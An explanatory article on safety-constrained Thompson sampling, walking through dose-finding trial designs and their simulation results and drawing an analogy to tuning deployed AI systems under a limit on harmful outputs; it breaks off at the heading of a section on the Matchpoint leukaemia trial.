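# Safety-Constrained Thompson Sampling: From Dose-Finding Trials to Tuning Deployed AI Systems

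## Thompson sampling, benefit and harm: the background

Thompson sampling is a statistical method for making the same choice repeatedly while learning which option is best. Each time, it picks an option at random, with a probability equal to the probability that the option is the best one given the evidence so far. William R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for clinical trials, and internet companies later used it to choose advertisements and recommendations. Safety-constrained Thompson sampling also estimates the harm from each option and uses those estimates to restrict which options it can pick. The clearest case is dose-finding, the early testing that looks for the right dose of a new drug. The same structure could in principle tune a deployed AI system, where an operator wants to find the most useful version without serving too many harmful answers during the search.

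In both dose-finding trials and the tuning of deployed AI systems, nobody can learn which setting is best without exposing someone to settings that may be worse. A setting is whatever the experimenter varies, such as a dose or a system prompt. An exposure is one patient treated, or one user interaction served, under a given setting. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, measures the harm of learning by how many patients receive a therapy that may not work, and argues that treating them well matters as much as treating future patients well.

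### The bandit problem

Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a slot machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at its own unknown rate, and the gambler learns about an arm only by pulling it. The gambler must choose between pulling the arm with the best record, which earns more now, and trying a neglected arm that may turn out to be better.

Berry works through a trial small enough to check by hand. Four patients arrive one at a time, two treatments are available, and every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Ignoring the results as they come in gives an expected success rate of 1/2, while the best possible strategy gives 5/9, or 0.556. If treatment 1 succeeds once and fails once in the first two patients, both treatments have an expected success rate of 1/2. The third patient should still get treatment 2, because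 doctors would learn more from it that could help the fourth. With 100 patients, the best strategy reaches about 0.649, close to the maximum of 2/3 that a doctor who knew both rates in advance would achieve.

Finding the best strategy means working backwards from the last patient through every possible history, and the computer storage this requires grows with the cube of the number of patients. Thompson's rule needs far less computation. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* quotes his proposal to let "some monotone increasing function of P" set the share of patients who get a treatment, where P is the current probability that the treatment beats the alternative. Using P itself as the share gives what is now called Thompson sampling. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, this seems to have been the first adaptive trial design proposed.

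Thompson sampling takes little computation, but it performs worse than the best strategy in very short trials. In Berry's example, the second patient's chance of success is 0.583 under the best strategy and works out to 0.528 under Thompson sampling, which keeps giving some patients the treatment that looks worse.

Regret is the usual measure of the benefit lost by not using the best acceptable setting from the start. If b* is that setting's success rate and b(t) is the success rate of the setting chosen at exposure t, regret after T exposures is the sum of b* − b(t). For K settings and yes-or-no outcomes, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) bounds the expected regret of Thompson sampling by a constant times √(K·T·ln T). This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per exposure shrinks towards zero. It covers only benefit, so a method can have low regret and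 still harm people while it learns.

### One draw and one update

The standard version counts successes and failures for each setting and uses a Beta distribution to show how likely each possible success rate is. Before any data, the distribution is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. A success changes Beta(α, β) to Beta(α + 1, β), and a failure changes it to Beta(α, β + 1), as *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) sets out. The updated distribution is called the posterior. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it narrows as the counts rise.

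Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with three settings. Settings 1 and 2 have each had a thousand trials, with 600 and 400 successes. Setting 3 has had five trials and two successes, so its posterior is Beta(3, 4), with a mean of about 0.43 and a very wide spread. A greedy rule, which always takes the highest mean, would choose setting 1 more or less forever. Thompson sampling draws one plausible success rate from each posterior and takes the setting with the highest draw. Suppose the draws come out at 0.61, 0.39 and 0.66. Setting 3 wins this turn. Over many repetitions the three settings win with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. (The tutorial also lists Beta(4, 6) for setting 3, which would put its share nearer 0.10. The five-trial history is the version that yields 0.18.)

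If the trial succeeds, setting 3 moves to Beta(4, 4) and its chance of winning the next draw rises to about 0.29. If it fails, setting 3 moves to Beta(3, 5) and that chance falls to about 0.10. Setting 2 gets almost no further trials, because a thousand observations have already ruled it out. Random exploration would have wasted half of its exploratory trials on setting 2.

The greedy rule can fail badly even when success rate is the only goal. Russo and colleagues simulated three settings with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the rule sometimes settled permanently on an inferior one. If the 0.7 setting succeeds on its first two trials, its estimated success rate stays above the 0.5 estimate for the untested settings, so the rule never tests them.

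### Finding a dose

Drug trials made harm part of the problem early on. A phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people, traditionally looks for the maximum tolerated dose. The trial team sets an acceptable rate of severe side effects, which oncologists call dose-limiting toxicities, and looks for the dose whose rate is closest to it. In *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019) define this as the dose k that minimises |θ − pₖ|, where pₖ is the dose's unknown toxicity rate and θ is the target rate, typically between 0.2 and 0.35.

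The dose with a toxicity rate closest to the target θ can exceed that target. With θ = 0.30 and two doses whose toxicity rates are 0.20 and 0.35, the formula selects the 0.35 dose. A stricter rule treats θ as a ceiling and selects the 0.20 dose. From here on, θ means the ceiling, the highest harm rate accepted in advance, except when discussing the maximum tolerated dose.

Most phase I trials have used the 3+3 design. In this design, as described in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019), three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. If two or more of the three or six patients have one, the trial ends and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose. The rule uses only the results at the current dose and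 has no target rate of severe side effects. Because the groups are small, a dose that is toxic to half of all patients has about a 17% chance of passing. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suspected that the design might still be used only because it is simple.

The continual reassessment method replaces the rule with a model. Clinicians first estimate the toxicity rate at each dose. A curve with one or two parameters joins the doses, so a side effect at one dose shifts the estimates at all the others. The model updates the curve after each group of patients, and the next group gets the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. Wheeler and colleagues report that many comparisons found the method better than 3+3 at identifying the right dose. The advantage depends on the trial, though. Hinsley simulated trials with only three doses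 and at most 18 patients in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*. The 3+3 design found the right dose 45.7% of the time on average, while the continual reassessment method found it between 36.1% and 49.3% of the time, depending on its starting assumptions and group size.

Thompson sampling needs one change to fit the same task. It draws a toxicity rate for each dose and chooses the dose whose draw is closest to θ. Aziz and colleagues proved that the expected number of patients on a wrong dose then grows only with the logarithm of the trial's size. The leading term is ln(n)/kl, where n is the number of patients and kl measures how hard the wrong dose is to tell apart from the right one. If the right dose has toxicity 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.45, the term is about 82 for a trial of 60 patients. That is more patients than the trial has, so the theorem gives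 no useful bound at that scale. For a million exposures the term is about 277, though the theorem adds a constant that can be large. Guarantees of this type are much more informative for a busy AI service than for the cancer trials that inspired them.

### Why toxicity alone stops being enough

Searching for a dose by toxicity alone makes sense if a higher dose always works better. That was a reasonable assumption for classical chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells, and the highest tolerable dose was also the best one. Many newer cancer drugs instead act on a specific molecule. Once the drug has occupied all of its targets, efficacy plateaus and a higher dose adds little but side effects. According to guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), doses below the maximum tolerated dose of such drugs may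 work about as well with fewer toxicities.

Levêque (2025) collects real cases in *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*. Ibrutinib, a leukaemia drug, fully occupies its target at around 140 mg a day, but regulators approved it at 420 mg. In a randomised comparison of two doses of trastuzumab deruxtecan in 152 lung cancer patients, response rates were similar, but 32% of patients had severe side effects at the lower dose and 59% at the higher.

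The case of sotorasib is less clear. At 960 mg a day, 32.7% of patients responded, against 24.8% at 240 mg, but severe toxicity was also higher, at 35.6% against 19.3%, and median survival barely differed (13 months against 11.7). The regulator kept the higher dose, a decision Levêque finds hard to understand. Choosing between the doses requires someone to judge how much added toxicity a higher response rate justifies, and more data on the two rates would not settle that question.

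Trials of such drugs need to estimate benefit as well as harm. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, argues convincingly that toxicity-only designs are structurally incapable of finding the best dose in this sense, since a method that uses no efficacy data cannot detect a plateau. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, found 491 papers that propose a new dose-finding design, of which 199 use both efficacy and toxicity. Some designs maximise efficacy subject to a limit on toxicity (91 papers), as safety-constrained Thompson sampling does, while others score each dose on a scale that trades one against the other (109). Bandit methods of any kind are rare in this literature and fall within a residual category that makes up 4.9% of the new designs.

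### Two posteriors

Suppose each setting k has an unknown benefit rate bₖ and an unknown harm rate hₖ. The method keeps a posterior for each. Before each exposure, it checks the harm posteriors against the limit θ to determine the admissible set, the settings that may be used next. It then draws a benefit rate for each admissible setting from its benefit posterior and uses the setting with the highest draw. After the exposure, it records whether the setting helped and whether it harmed, and updates the corresponding posteriors.

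Setting 3 had two successes in five trials. If one of those trials also caused harm, the setting's harm posterior is Beta(2, 5), and the probability that its harm rate exceeds θ = 0.30 is about 0.42. One more trial would lower that probability to 0.33 if it caused no harm, or raise it to 0.65 if it did. The method bars a setting when this probability exceeds a gate threshold, which might be anywhere in that range. With so few trials, a single outcome can determine whether the setting is barred.

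The choice of prior matters a great deal here. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, criticise the uniform prior for treating a 95% response rate as being as plausible as a 50% one. The uniform prior is even stranger for harm, because it puts the probability that the harm rate exceeds a limit of 0.30 at 0.70 before anyone has been treated. A gate threshold of 0.50 would therefore bar every setting from the start. Sokolova and colleagues describe an older remedy, which counts earlier evidence as if it were patients already seen. Adding ten such patients, one of whom had a toxic event, to the uniform prior gives Beta(2, 10) and lowers the probability of exceeding the limit to about 0.11.

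The structure contains nothing specific to drugs.

| Role | Dose-finding trial | Deployed AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Dose | Steering strength, fine-tuned version or system prompt |
| Exposure | One patient | One user interaction |
| Benefit | Response to treatment | Task completed, or answer rated helpful |
| Harm | Dose-limiting toxicity | Output that a judge flags as harmful |

Steering strength is how much an operator shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and a system prompt is the standing instruction placed before every conversation. The judge is the classifier, model or person that labels outputs. Doses have a natural order, so the continual reassessment method can connect them with a curve. Steering strengths are also ordered, but system prompts are not, so results for one prompt may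 not help predict results for another.

### What "separate" can mean

The phrase "separate posteriors for benefit and harm" can make three different claims.

Benefit and harm can have separate models, each with its own parameters. *Challenges and Innovations in Phase I Dose-Finding Designs for Molecularly Targeted Agents* (Yin and Shen, 2016) reviews a design by Peter Thall and John Cook that uses separate dose curves for toxicity and efficacy. The efficacy curve can bend, and a further parameter, c, links the two outcomes within a patient.

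It can also mean independent random draws. An algorithm may sample a benefit rate and a harm rate separately, or sample the two together as a pair. The two procedures are equivalent if the posteriors are independent. But if settings that help more also appear to harm more, separate draws will produce pairs that are unlikely given the data. A method that only checks the harm posterior against a threshold doesn't draw a harm rate.

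Finally, it can mean independent outcomes: whether a patient responds has no bearing on whether the same patient suffers a toxic event. This is a claim about biology, or about users and models, and it may well be false. In Thall and Cook's model the chance that a patient benefits without harm is

b(1 − h) − b(1 − b)·h(1 − h)·(eᶜ − 1)/(eᶜ + 1).

With b = 0.5 and h = 0.3, the chance of benefit without harm is 35% if the two outcomes are independent (c = 0). Other values of c give between about 30% and 40%, and without the model's restrictions the chance could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. A design that rewards benefit without harm has to estimate this chance correctly. A design that checks h against a limit and then ranks settings by b needs only the two rates, which simple counts estimate correctly even when the outcomes are correlated.

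### What a harm limit can bind

"Keep harm below 30%" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the average over a whole trial. If twenty of forty patients receive a dose with a toxicity rate of 0.10 and the other twenty receive one with a rate of 0.50, the average is 0.30. The trial complies, even though twenty people received a dose far over the limit.

A stricter limit applies to the expected harm of each choice, so that no exposure uses a setting whose true harm rate exceeds θ. Because the true rates are unknown at the start, a method needs a safe baseline, which is a setting already known to respect the limit. Even then, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Cumulative violation measures breaches of this limit by adding up every excess over θ, without letting rounds below θ offset those above it. In the forty-patient trial, the cumulative violation is 20 × 0.20 = 4, even though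 the average excess is zero.

The strictest safety limit applies to every outcome, so that no patient suffers a toxic event and no user sees a harmful answer. Choosing among settings cannot guarantee this unless some setting never causes harm. At a harm rate of 5%, the chance of no harmful events in forty exposures is only about 13%. At a rate of one in ten thousand, a million interactions still produce about a hundred harmful events. Preventing these events requires a mechanism that acts on individual cases, such as a filter that blocks an output before the user sees it.

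## Thompson sampling with an admissible set in simulated cancer trials

A cancer trial with six doses and 60 patients averages ten patients per dose, too few to estimate a dose's benefit and harm from those patients alone. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2021), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, therefore linked the doses with two curves, one for toxicity and one for efficacy. They used Thompson sampling to choose doses in simulated trials, with an admissible set to keep patients away from doses that looked too toxic. Because researchers set the true rates in a simulation, they can count exactly how many patients received a dose over the harm limit.

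### The toxicity and efficacy curves

The toxicity rate of dose k is

hₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁uₖ)).

A higher β₀ raises the modeled toxicity of every dose, and β₁, which is always positive, sets how steeply toxicity rises with dose. The number uₖ represents dose k but isn't in milligrams. Doctors guess the toxicity rates before the trial, and statisticians choose the uₖ so that the curve with β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1 passes through those guesses. In the simulations with both outcomes, the guesses for the six doses were 2%, 6%, 12%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The prior for β₀ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100, wide enough for a few patients' results to override the guesses.

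The efficacy curve has a similar form but can level off:

bₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ₀ − γ₁vⱼ)), where j is the smaller of k and τ.

Efficacy rises with the dose up to the parameter τ, the dose at which the plateau begins, and stays the same from there. If doctors have no opinion about where the plateau starts, every dose has the same prior probability of being τ. The whole model comes from *Phase I/II dose-finding design for molecularly targeted agent* (Riviere, Yuan and colleagues, 2016) and treats response and toxicity as independent outcomes.

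With a plateau, several doses can be equally effective, and the least toxic of them is the obvious choice. Aziz and colleagues therefore define the best dose as

k* = min{k : bₖ = max bₗ over all doses l with hₗ ≤ θ}.

The best dose is the lowest one that reaches the highest efficacy among the doses within the harm limit. Definitions differ between designs. *A flexible design for advanced Phase I/II clinical trials*, for example, also requires the best dose to exceed a minimum efficacy. Aziz and colleagues put that requirement into the admissible set.

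### One round of the algorithm

The posterior for these curves has no simple form like the Beta distribution, so a computer draws from it by simulation. Suppose θ = 0.35 and the draw for toxicity is β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 1.2. The drawn toxicity rates for the six doses are 2%, 6%, 13%, 24%, 37% and 50%, so doses 1 to 4 count as safe in this round.

Suppose the efficacy draw is γ₀ = 0.4, γ₁ = 1 and τ = 3. The simulations use prior efficacy guesses of 12%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 59%, so this draw gives efficacy rates of 17% for dose 1, 27% for dose 2 and 39% for doses 3 to 6. Doses 3 and 4 are both safe and tie for the highest efficacy, so the algorithm picks dose 3, the lower of the two. If the draw had put the plateau at dose 5, dose 4 would have had an efficacy of 50% and the algorithm would have picked it.

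The next patients receive the chosen dose, and their results update both posteriors. In the simulations, three patients at a time received the same dose, because doctors usually need three to four weeks to see whether a cancer drug causes a toxic event. A trial of 60 patients therefore allows only 20 decisions.

At the end of the trial, the design puts the average parameter values and the most likely τ into the two curves, instead of drawing at random, and recommends the best dose according to those curves. Drawing at random is reasonable when choosing the next patients' dose, but it is a poor way to choose the dose for larger trials.

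### Why plain sampling reaches high doses too often

Every draw produces a complete toxicity curve, and early in a trial these curves vary widely. Some are so low that all six doses appear safe. When the aim is to find the dose closest to a target toxicity, drawing such a curve means the next patients get the top dose, even if nobody has yet received the doses just below it.

In one scenario from Aziz and colleagues' toxicity-only simulations, each trial had 36 patients, the target toxicity rate was 30%, and the six doses had true toxicity rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 47% and 53%. Plain Thompson sampling gave the top dose to 15.7% of patients and the dose below it to 6.8%. The continual reassessment method, which uses the same curve but always chooses the dose that looks best on average, gave the top dose to 6.3%.

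They proposed two remedies. The first, TS(ε), still draws a dose at random but accepts it only if its estimated toxicity is within ε of the estimate for the dose the continual reassessment method would choose. Otherwise it draws again, up to 50 times, and then uses the least toxic of the 50 doses drawn. Setting ε to 0 reproduces the continual reassessment method, and setting it to 1 gives plain Thompson sampling. The simulations used ε = 0.05. When neighbouring doses differ in toxicity by ten percentage points, that margin often leaves only one dose to choose from, which helps explain why TS(0.05) gave the top dose to 6.1% of patients, almost the same share as the continual reassessment method.

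TS_A restricts the doses instead. It uses many draws to estimate qₖ, the probability that dose k is the best, then sets qₖ to zero for every dose outside the admissible set and rescales the rest. Suppose the six probabilities are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and only the first three doses are admissible. TS_A then picks among those three with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. In the scenario above, it gave the top dose to 1.3% of patients.

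Rescaling makes TS_A more cautious than a rule that chooses the best admissible dose in each draw. Under that rule, dose 3 would be chosen whenever dose 4, 5 or 6 was the best in the draw, because efficacy would still be rising at dose 3. Its probability of being chosen would then be 0.80. TS_A instead spreads the probability of doses 4, 5 and 6 across dose 3 and the lower doses.

### The three admissibility rules

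When a trial measures both outcomes, a dose is admissible if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Patients have already received the dose, or it is the lowest dose that nobody has received yet.
2. The posterior probability that its toxicity rate exceeds θ is no higher than the gate threshold, which was 0.9 in the simulations.
3. If more than three patients have received it, the posterior probability that its efficacy exceeds 20% is at least 0.4.

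A gate threshold of 0.9 bars a dose only when it is very probably too toxic. Under a simple count with a uniform prior, the probability that a dose's toxicity exceeds 35% is 0.87 after toxic events in two of the first three patients, and 0.80 after three in six. The dose stays admissible in both cases. Three events in three patients, or four in six, would bar it. The actual design uses the fitted curve, so results at other doses would shift these figures, but the gate remains permissive.

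The gate also excludes no doses at the start. Under the prior described above, the probability of exceeding the limit is about 0.38 for the lowest dose and 0.51 for the highest, so a gate at 0.9 would let the first patient receive the top dose. One-step escalation prevents this by allowing a trial to move up only to the next untested dose. A start-up phase, which Aziz and colleagues used for every design, adds protection by starting at the lowest dose and moving up until the first toxic event.

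The simulations were never run with just one rule removed, so we can't tell exactly how much protection each rule provides. In the toxicity-only version, where the gate compares each dose with the dose closest to the target, thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 performed about equally well, which suggests that the precise threshold matters little. One-step escalation requires knowing which untested setting is the next mildest, so it can't be used for unordered settings such as system prompts.

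The gate also treats all dose-limiting toxicities alike, although some are much worse than others. In *Multiarmed Bandit Designs for Phase I Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Jin, Pang and Alemayehu (2023) considered trials that record several types of toxicity that differ in importance.

### What the comparison design does differently

Aziz and colleagues compared plain sampling and TS_A with MTA-RA, which uses the same admissible set but much less randomness. Riviere and colleagues had published MTA-RA with the two-curve model, and Marie-Karelle Riviere is also an author of the Aziz paper.

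MTA-RA first calculates the probability that each dose is the start of the plateau. It keeps the doses whose probability is within a certain margin of the highest and picks one of them at random. The margin starts at 0.2 and shrinks steadily to zero over the trial. Halfway through, it is 0.1, so if the most likely starting point has a probability of 0.32, a dose with 0.28 is kept and one with 0.15 is dropped. MTA-RA then estimates the efficacy of each dose, given the starting point it picked, and chooses the admissible dose with the highest estimate, or the lowest such dose if several tie.

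Toxicity affects that choice only by determining which doses are admissible. If the probability that an admissible dose exceeds the limit is 0.7, MTA-RA treats it exactly like one that is almost certainly safe. Thompson sampling also draws a toxicity curve, and the same dose counts as safe in only about 30% of the draws. It therefore assigns the dose gradually less often as evidence of harm accumulates, long before the dose becomes inadmissible. The basic method described earlier, which checks harm against a threshold and then draws only benefit rates, is closer to MTA-RA in this respect.

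Riviere and colleagues released software for MTA-RA and wrote that it was going to be applied in more than two phase I trials. Aziz and colleagues' evidence for TS_A comes entirely from simulation.

### Results near the harm limit

The simulations with both outcomes used six doses, 60 patients, a harm limit of 0.35 and 2,000 simulated trials for each design in each of 13 scenarios. The results for four of these scenarios are below.

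| Scenario | Result | MTA-RA | Plain sampling | TS_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Patients given a dose over the limit | 39.0% | 21.8% | 10.6% |
| 5 | Best dose recommended | 25.9% | 40.0% | 30.6% |
| 5 | Dose over the limit recommended | 50.4% | 21.6% | 15.2% |
| 13 | Patients given a dose over the limit | 10.8% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| 13 | Best dose recommended | 50.3% | 39.0% | 37.5% |
| 13 | Dose over the limit recommended | 9.7% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
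| 9 | Trial stopped early | 18.8% | 49.0% | 50.5% |
| 9 | Dose over the limit recommended | 41.2% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| 10 | Trial stopped early | 91.8% | 61.9% | 94.1% |
| 10 | Dose over the limit recommended | 4.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |

In scenario 5, dose 4 is slightly too toxic. It helps 70% of patients and harms 40%, while dose 3 helps 50% and harms 25%. The gate can hardly ever rule out dose 4 because the whole trial has only 60 patients. If 40% of the patients on dose 4 had toxic events, a simple count would need about 150 patients on that dose alone before the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds 35% passed 0.9. MTA-RA therefore kept using dose 4 and recommended it 40.6% of the time, more often than any other dose.

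Compared with MTA-RA, plain sampling nearly halved the share of patients on doses over the limit, even though it had no admissible set, and TS_A halved it again. In a trial of 60 patients, that is about 23 people under MTA-RA, 13 under plain sampling and 6 under TS_A. Response rates fell too. Based on the published rates, patients in trials that ran to the end responded 53% of the time under MTA-RA, 47% under plain sampling and 43% under TS_A, and toxic events occurred in 29%, 25% and 21% of them, respectively.

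All three designs have average toxicity below 35%, so they would all satisfy the kind of limit on average harm that the SEEDA algorithm enforces. Their cumulative violations differ clearly, at about 2.1 per completed trial for MTA-RA, 1.5 for plain sampling and 0.5 for TS_A.

Scenario 13 is the reverse case. The best dose harms 30% of patients, just inside the limit, and helps 55%, while the dose below it helps only 35%. TS_A recommended the best dose in 37.5% of trials and the lower dose in 31.6%. MTA-RA recommended the best dose in 50.3% of trials.

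The same mechanism explains both results. Doses with 30% and 40% toxicity are equally far from a limit of 35%, and a trial of this size can't reliably show which side of the limit either is on. A method that avoids doses with a fair chance of being too toxic will therefore also avoid some good ones. How many good doses a trial should give up to spare patients a toxic one depends on how bad each mistake is, which the simulations can't determine.

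Aziz and colleagues report that TS_A recommended the best dose more often than MTA-RA in five of the six scenarios where efficacy levels off at an acceptable toxicity. Its lead in those five ranged from 0.1 to 4.5 percentage points. With 2,000 trials per design, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about three points, so several of these leads are weak evidence that TS_A is better. In the sixth, scenario 13, TS_A trailed by 12.8 points. The safety results are much more consistent. In every scenario that had doses over the limit, TS_A gave them to fewer patients than MTA-RA did.

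Plain Thompson sampling did worse in scenario 7, where the two highest doses had toxicity rates of 40% and 50%. It gave those doses to 15.2% of patients, compared with 12.4% under MTA-RA and 7.8% under TS_A. Sampling a toxicity curve helps most when a dose near the limit looks attractive, but it doesn't prevent occasional jumps to the highest doses.

Thirteen scenarios can't show which design is best in general either. *Statistical Operating Characteristics of Current Early Phase Dose Finding Designs* (2024) compared several other designs that use both outcomes and found that their ranking changed with the shape of the dose-response curves and the measure of success.

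### Stopping when no dose is good enough

In scenario 10 the right decision is to end the trial, because the three lowest doses help at most 5% of patients and the others harm at least 55%. TS_A stopped early in 94.1% of trials and MTA-RA in 91.8%. Plain sampling stopped early in only 61.9%, and in another 19.7% it recommended dose 4, which harms 55% of patients. The admissible set explains the difference, and its efficacy rule matters as much as its toxicity rule. If none of the first six patients on a dose responds, a simple calculation from that count gives a probability of 0.21 that the dose's efficacy exceeds 20%. The required probability is 0.4, so the dose is excluded.

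Scenario 9 is more debatable. Only the lowest dose is within the limit, with 25% toxicity and a 30% response rate. TS_A stopped early in half of the trials, which Aziz and colleagues count as a success because the dose isn't very effective. But that dose is the best one under their own formal definition. TS_A recommended it about as often as MTA-RA did (39.8% of trials against 40.0%), but recommended a dose over the limit far less often (9.8% against 41.2%).

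The published patient figures evidently leave out everyone treated in a trial that stopped early, which matters in such scenarios. The shares of patients across the six doses always add up to 100% minus the share of trials that stopped early. In scenario 9, for example, they add up to 49.5% for TS_A, which stopped early in 50.5% of trials. The published share of patients given doses over the limit in that scenario was 18.3% under TS_A and 49.3% under MTA-RA. Among patients in trials that ran to the end, the shares were about 37% and 61%. TS_A still does better, but by a smaller margin, and the figures don't show what happened to patients in the stopped trials. The correction hardly changes the results for scenario 5, where few trials stopped.

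### What the proof covers

The logarithmic bound mentioned earlier applies only to a version simpler than any of these. It tracks toxicity alone, gives each dose its own uniform prior, ignores the order of the doses and has no admissible set. In full, the bound on the expected number of patients who receive a wrong dose k is

(1 + δ) · ln(n) / kl(pₖ, dₖ*) + C.

Here δ can be any positive number, and C is a constant that depends on δ, the target and the true toxicity rates. The term dₖ* is the toxicity of the right dose or its mirror image on the other side of the target, whichever is closer to pₖ. The mirror image matters because, under this definition, a dose five points above the target is as good as one five points below.

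The proof sorts the occasions on which the algorithm chooses a wrong dose by what went wrong:

- The dose's observed toxicity rate was misleading. This becomes rare once enough patients have received the dose, so it adds only a constant.
- The observed rate was accurate but the random draw strayed from it. This produces the logarithm, because the posterior must narrow before such draws become rare.
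- Both were accurate, and the wrong dose won because the draw for the right dose landed too far from the target. This also adds only a constant, but it took a new argument to show it. In an ordinary bandit problem the best setting's draw only has to be high enough, while here it has to fall inside an interval around the target.

Aziz and colleagues also proved a matching lower limit. If the right dose's toxicity differs from the target, any design that works well for every possible pattern of toxicity rates must, in the long run, use each wrong dose k at least ln(n)/kl(pₖ, dₖ*) times. Some patients will therefore keep receiving doses that are too toxic, but their share of the total will shrink.

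This guarantee is about finding the target dose. Giving a patient a dose that is too weak counts the same as giving one that is too toxic, so the guarantee doesn't specifically limit harm. The version with the proof also performs poorly in small trials. In the 36-patient scenario described above, it recommended the right dose 22.6% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the continual reassessment method and 16.7% for choosing one of the six doses at random.

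Neither TS_A nor plain sampling with two outcomes has a proof of this kind. Aziz and colleagues call finding a practical design with useful guarantees for finite trials "a crucial research question".

### Sampling without a dose curve

The two-curve model requires guesses about every dose and a fair amount of computing. Kojima (2022), in *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, tried to avoid it by adding Thompson sampling to the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN. This popular design uses only the share of patients with toxic events at the current dose. For a target of 30%, the trial moves up a dose if the share is below 23.6%, moves down if it is above 35.8%, and otherwise stays. If the posterior probability that a dose's toxicity is above the target exceeds 0.95, the trial drops that dose and all higher ones.

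In Kojima's version, the algorithm draws a toxicity rate for every dose tried so far, each from its own Beta posterior. If any draws fall between 23.6% and 35.8%, the next patients receive the dose with the highest draw in that range. If no draws fall in the range but some fall below it, the trial moves up one dose.

Thompson sampling with an admissible set performed badly in Kojima's simulations, which ran 10,000 trials of 36 patients for each scenario. When the highest of six doses was the right one, ordinary BOIN identified it 48.9% of the time and the Thompson sampling version 17.4%. On average, 10.3 patients received that dose under BOIN and 2.3 under Thompson sampling. Kojima attributes this to draws varying too much when a trial has only 20 to 40 patients.

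This holds a trial back. If each of four doses has been tried in three patients without a toxic event, the posterior for each dose is Beta(1, 4). A draw from that posterior has about a 17% chance of landing in the target interval, so the chance that at least one of the four draws lands there is about 53%. In roughly half of the rounds, the next patients therefore return to a dose that has caused no toxic events, when the trial should be moving to a higher one. Aziz and colleagues' plain sampling had the opposite fault, because a single low curve made all the higher doses look safe.

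Kojima's most successful changes reduced the randomness. One version accepts a draw only if it is within five percentage points of the observed rate. It identified the top dose more often than ordinary BOIN (53.8% of the time) but did worse when one of the three lowest doses was the right one. Another removes the sampling by using the posterior mean instead of a draw. It beat ordinary BOIN in four of the six scenarios, by at most two percentage points. Kojima's results give little reason to choose doses by random draws in trials this small, unless the model shares information between doses.

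### Finding the best acceptable setting in a long experiment

Random draws are much less of a problem with thousands of observations. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Constrained Best Arm Identification with Thompson Sampling*, studied how to find the most beneficial setting whose harm is within a limit, given a fixed number of observations. They judge their method, BFAI-TS, only by whether its final choice is correct, not by the benefit or harm during the search.

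Plain Thompson sampling has a weakness under that standard. As it becomes more certain which setting is best, it uses that setting almost every time and learns very little about the rivals. This is good for the people in the experiment but slows down the final identification. BFAI-TS corrects it as follows:

1. Draw a benefit rate and a harm rate for every setting, and find the setting with the highest drawn benefit among those whose drawn harm is within the limit.
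2. With probability β, use that setting.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing until a different setting wins, and use that one.

Setting β to 1 gives plain sampling, and Yang and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a simple default. They proved that the posterior probability of a wrong answer shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate, and that with the ideal β it shrinks at the fastest exponential rate any method can achieve.

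One test used results from a trial of secukinumab, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. It compared a placebo with four doses and required an infection rate below 25%. The correct dose was 75 mg, which had a response rate of 46.9% and an infection rate of 18.4%. After 3,500 observations, plain sampling chose the wrong dose 18% of the time, and BFAI-TS with β at 0.5 did so 13% of the time. After 8,000 observations, these error rates fell to 6% and 5%, and BFAI-TS with the ideal β had an error rate of 1%.

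The test provides little evidence about real dose-finding. Nearly all the difficulty is in telling 75 mg from 150 mg, which had a response rate of 46.5%, and choosing the wrong one would hardly affect patients. Yang and colleagues also gave each observation a variance of 0.01. A yes-or-no response with a probability near 47% has a variance of about 0.25, so one simulated observation provides as much information about response as 25 patients. On that scale, 3,500 observations correspond to roughly 87,000 people. The simulation also treated the rates observed in the original trial as the true ones, which put 25 mg over the infection limit, at 25.9%, while doses three and six times as high were within it.

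BFAI-TS has no gate and never permanently bars a setting. In the long run, a setting over the harm limit still receives a fixed share of the exposures. If that setting also appears more beneficial than the best acceptable one, its share is larger the closer its harm is to the limit. If every setting's drawn harm rate exceeds the limit, the algorithm picks a setting at random, and the most harmful one is as likely to be picked as any other.

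## The Matchpoint leukaemia trial: efficacy and toxicity with real patients

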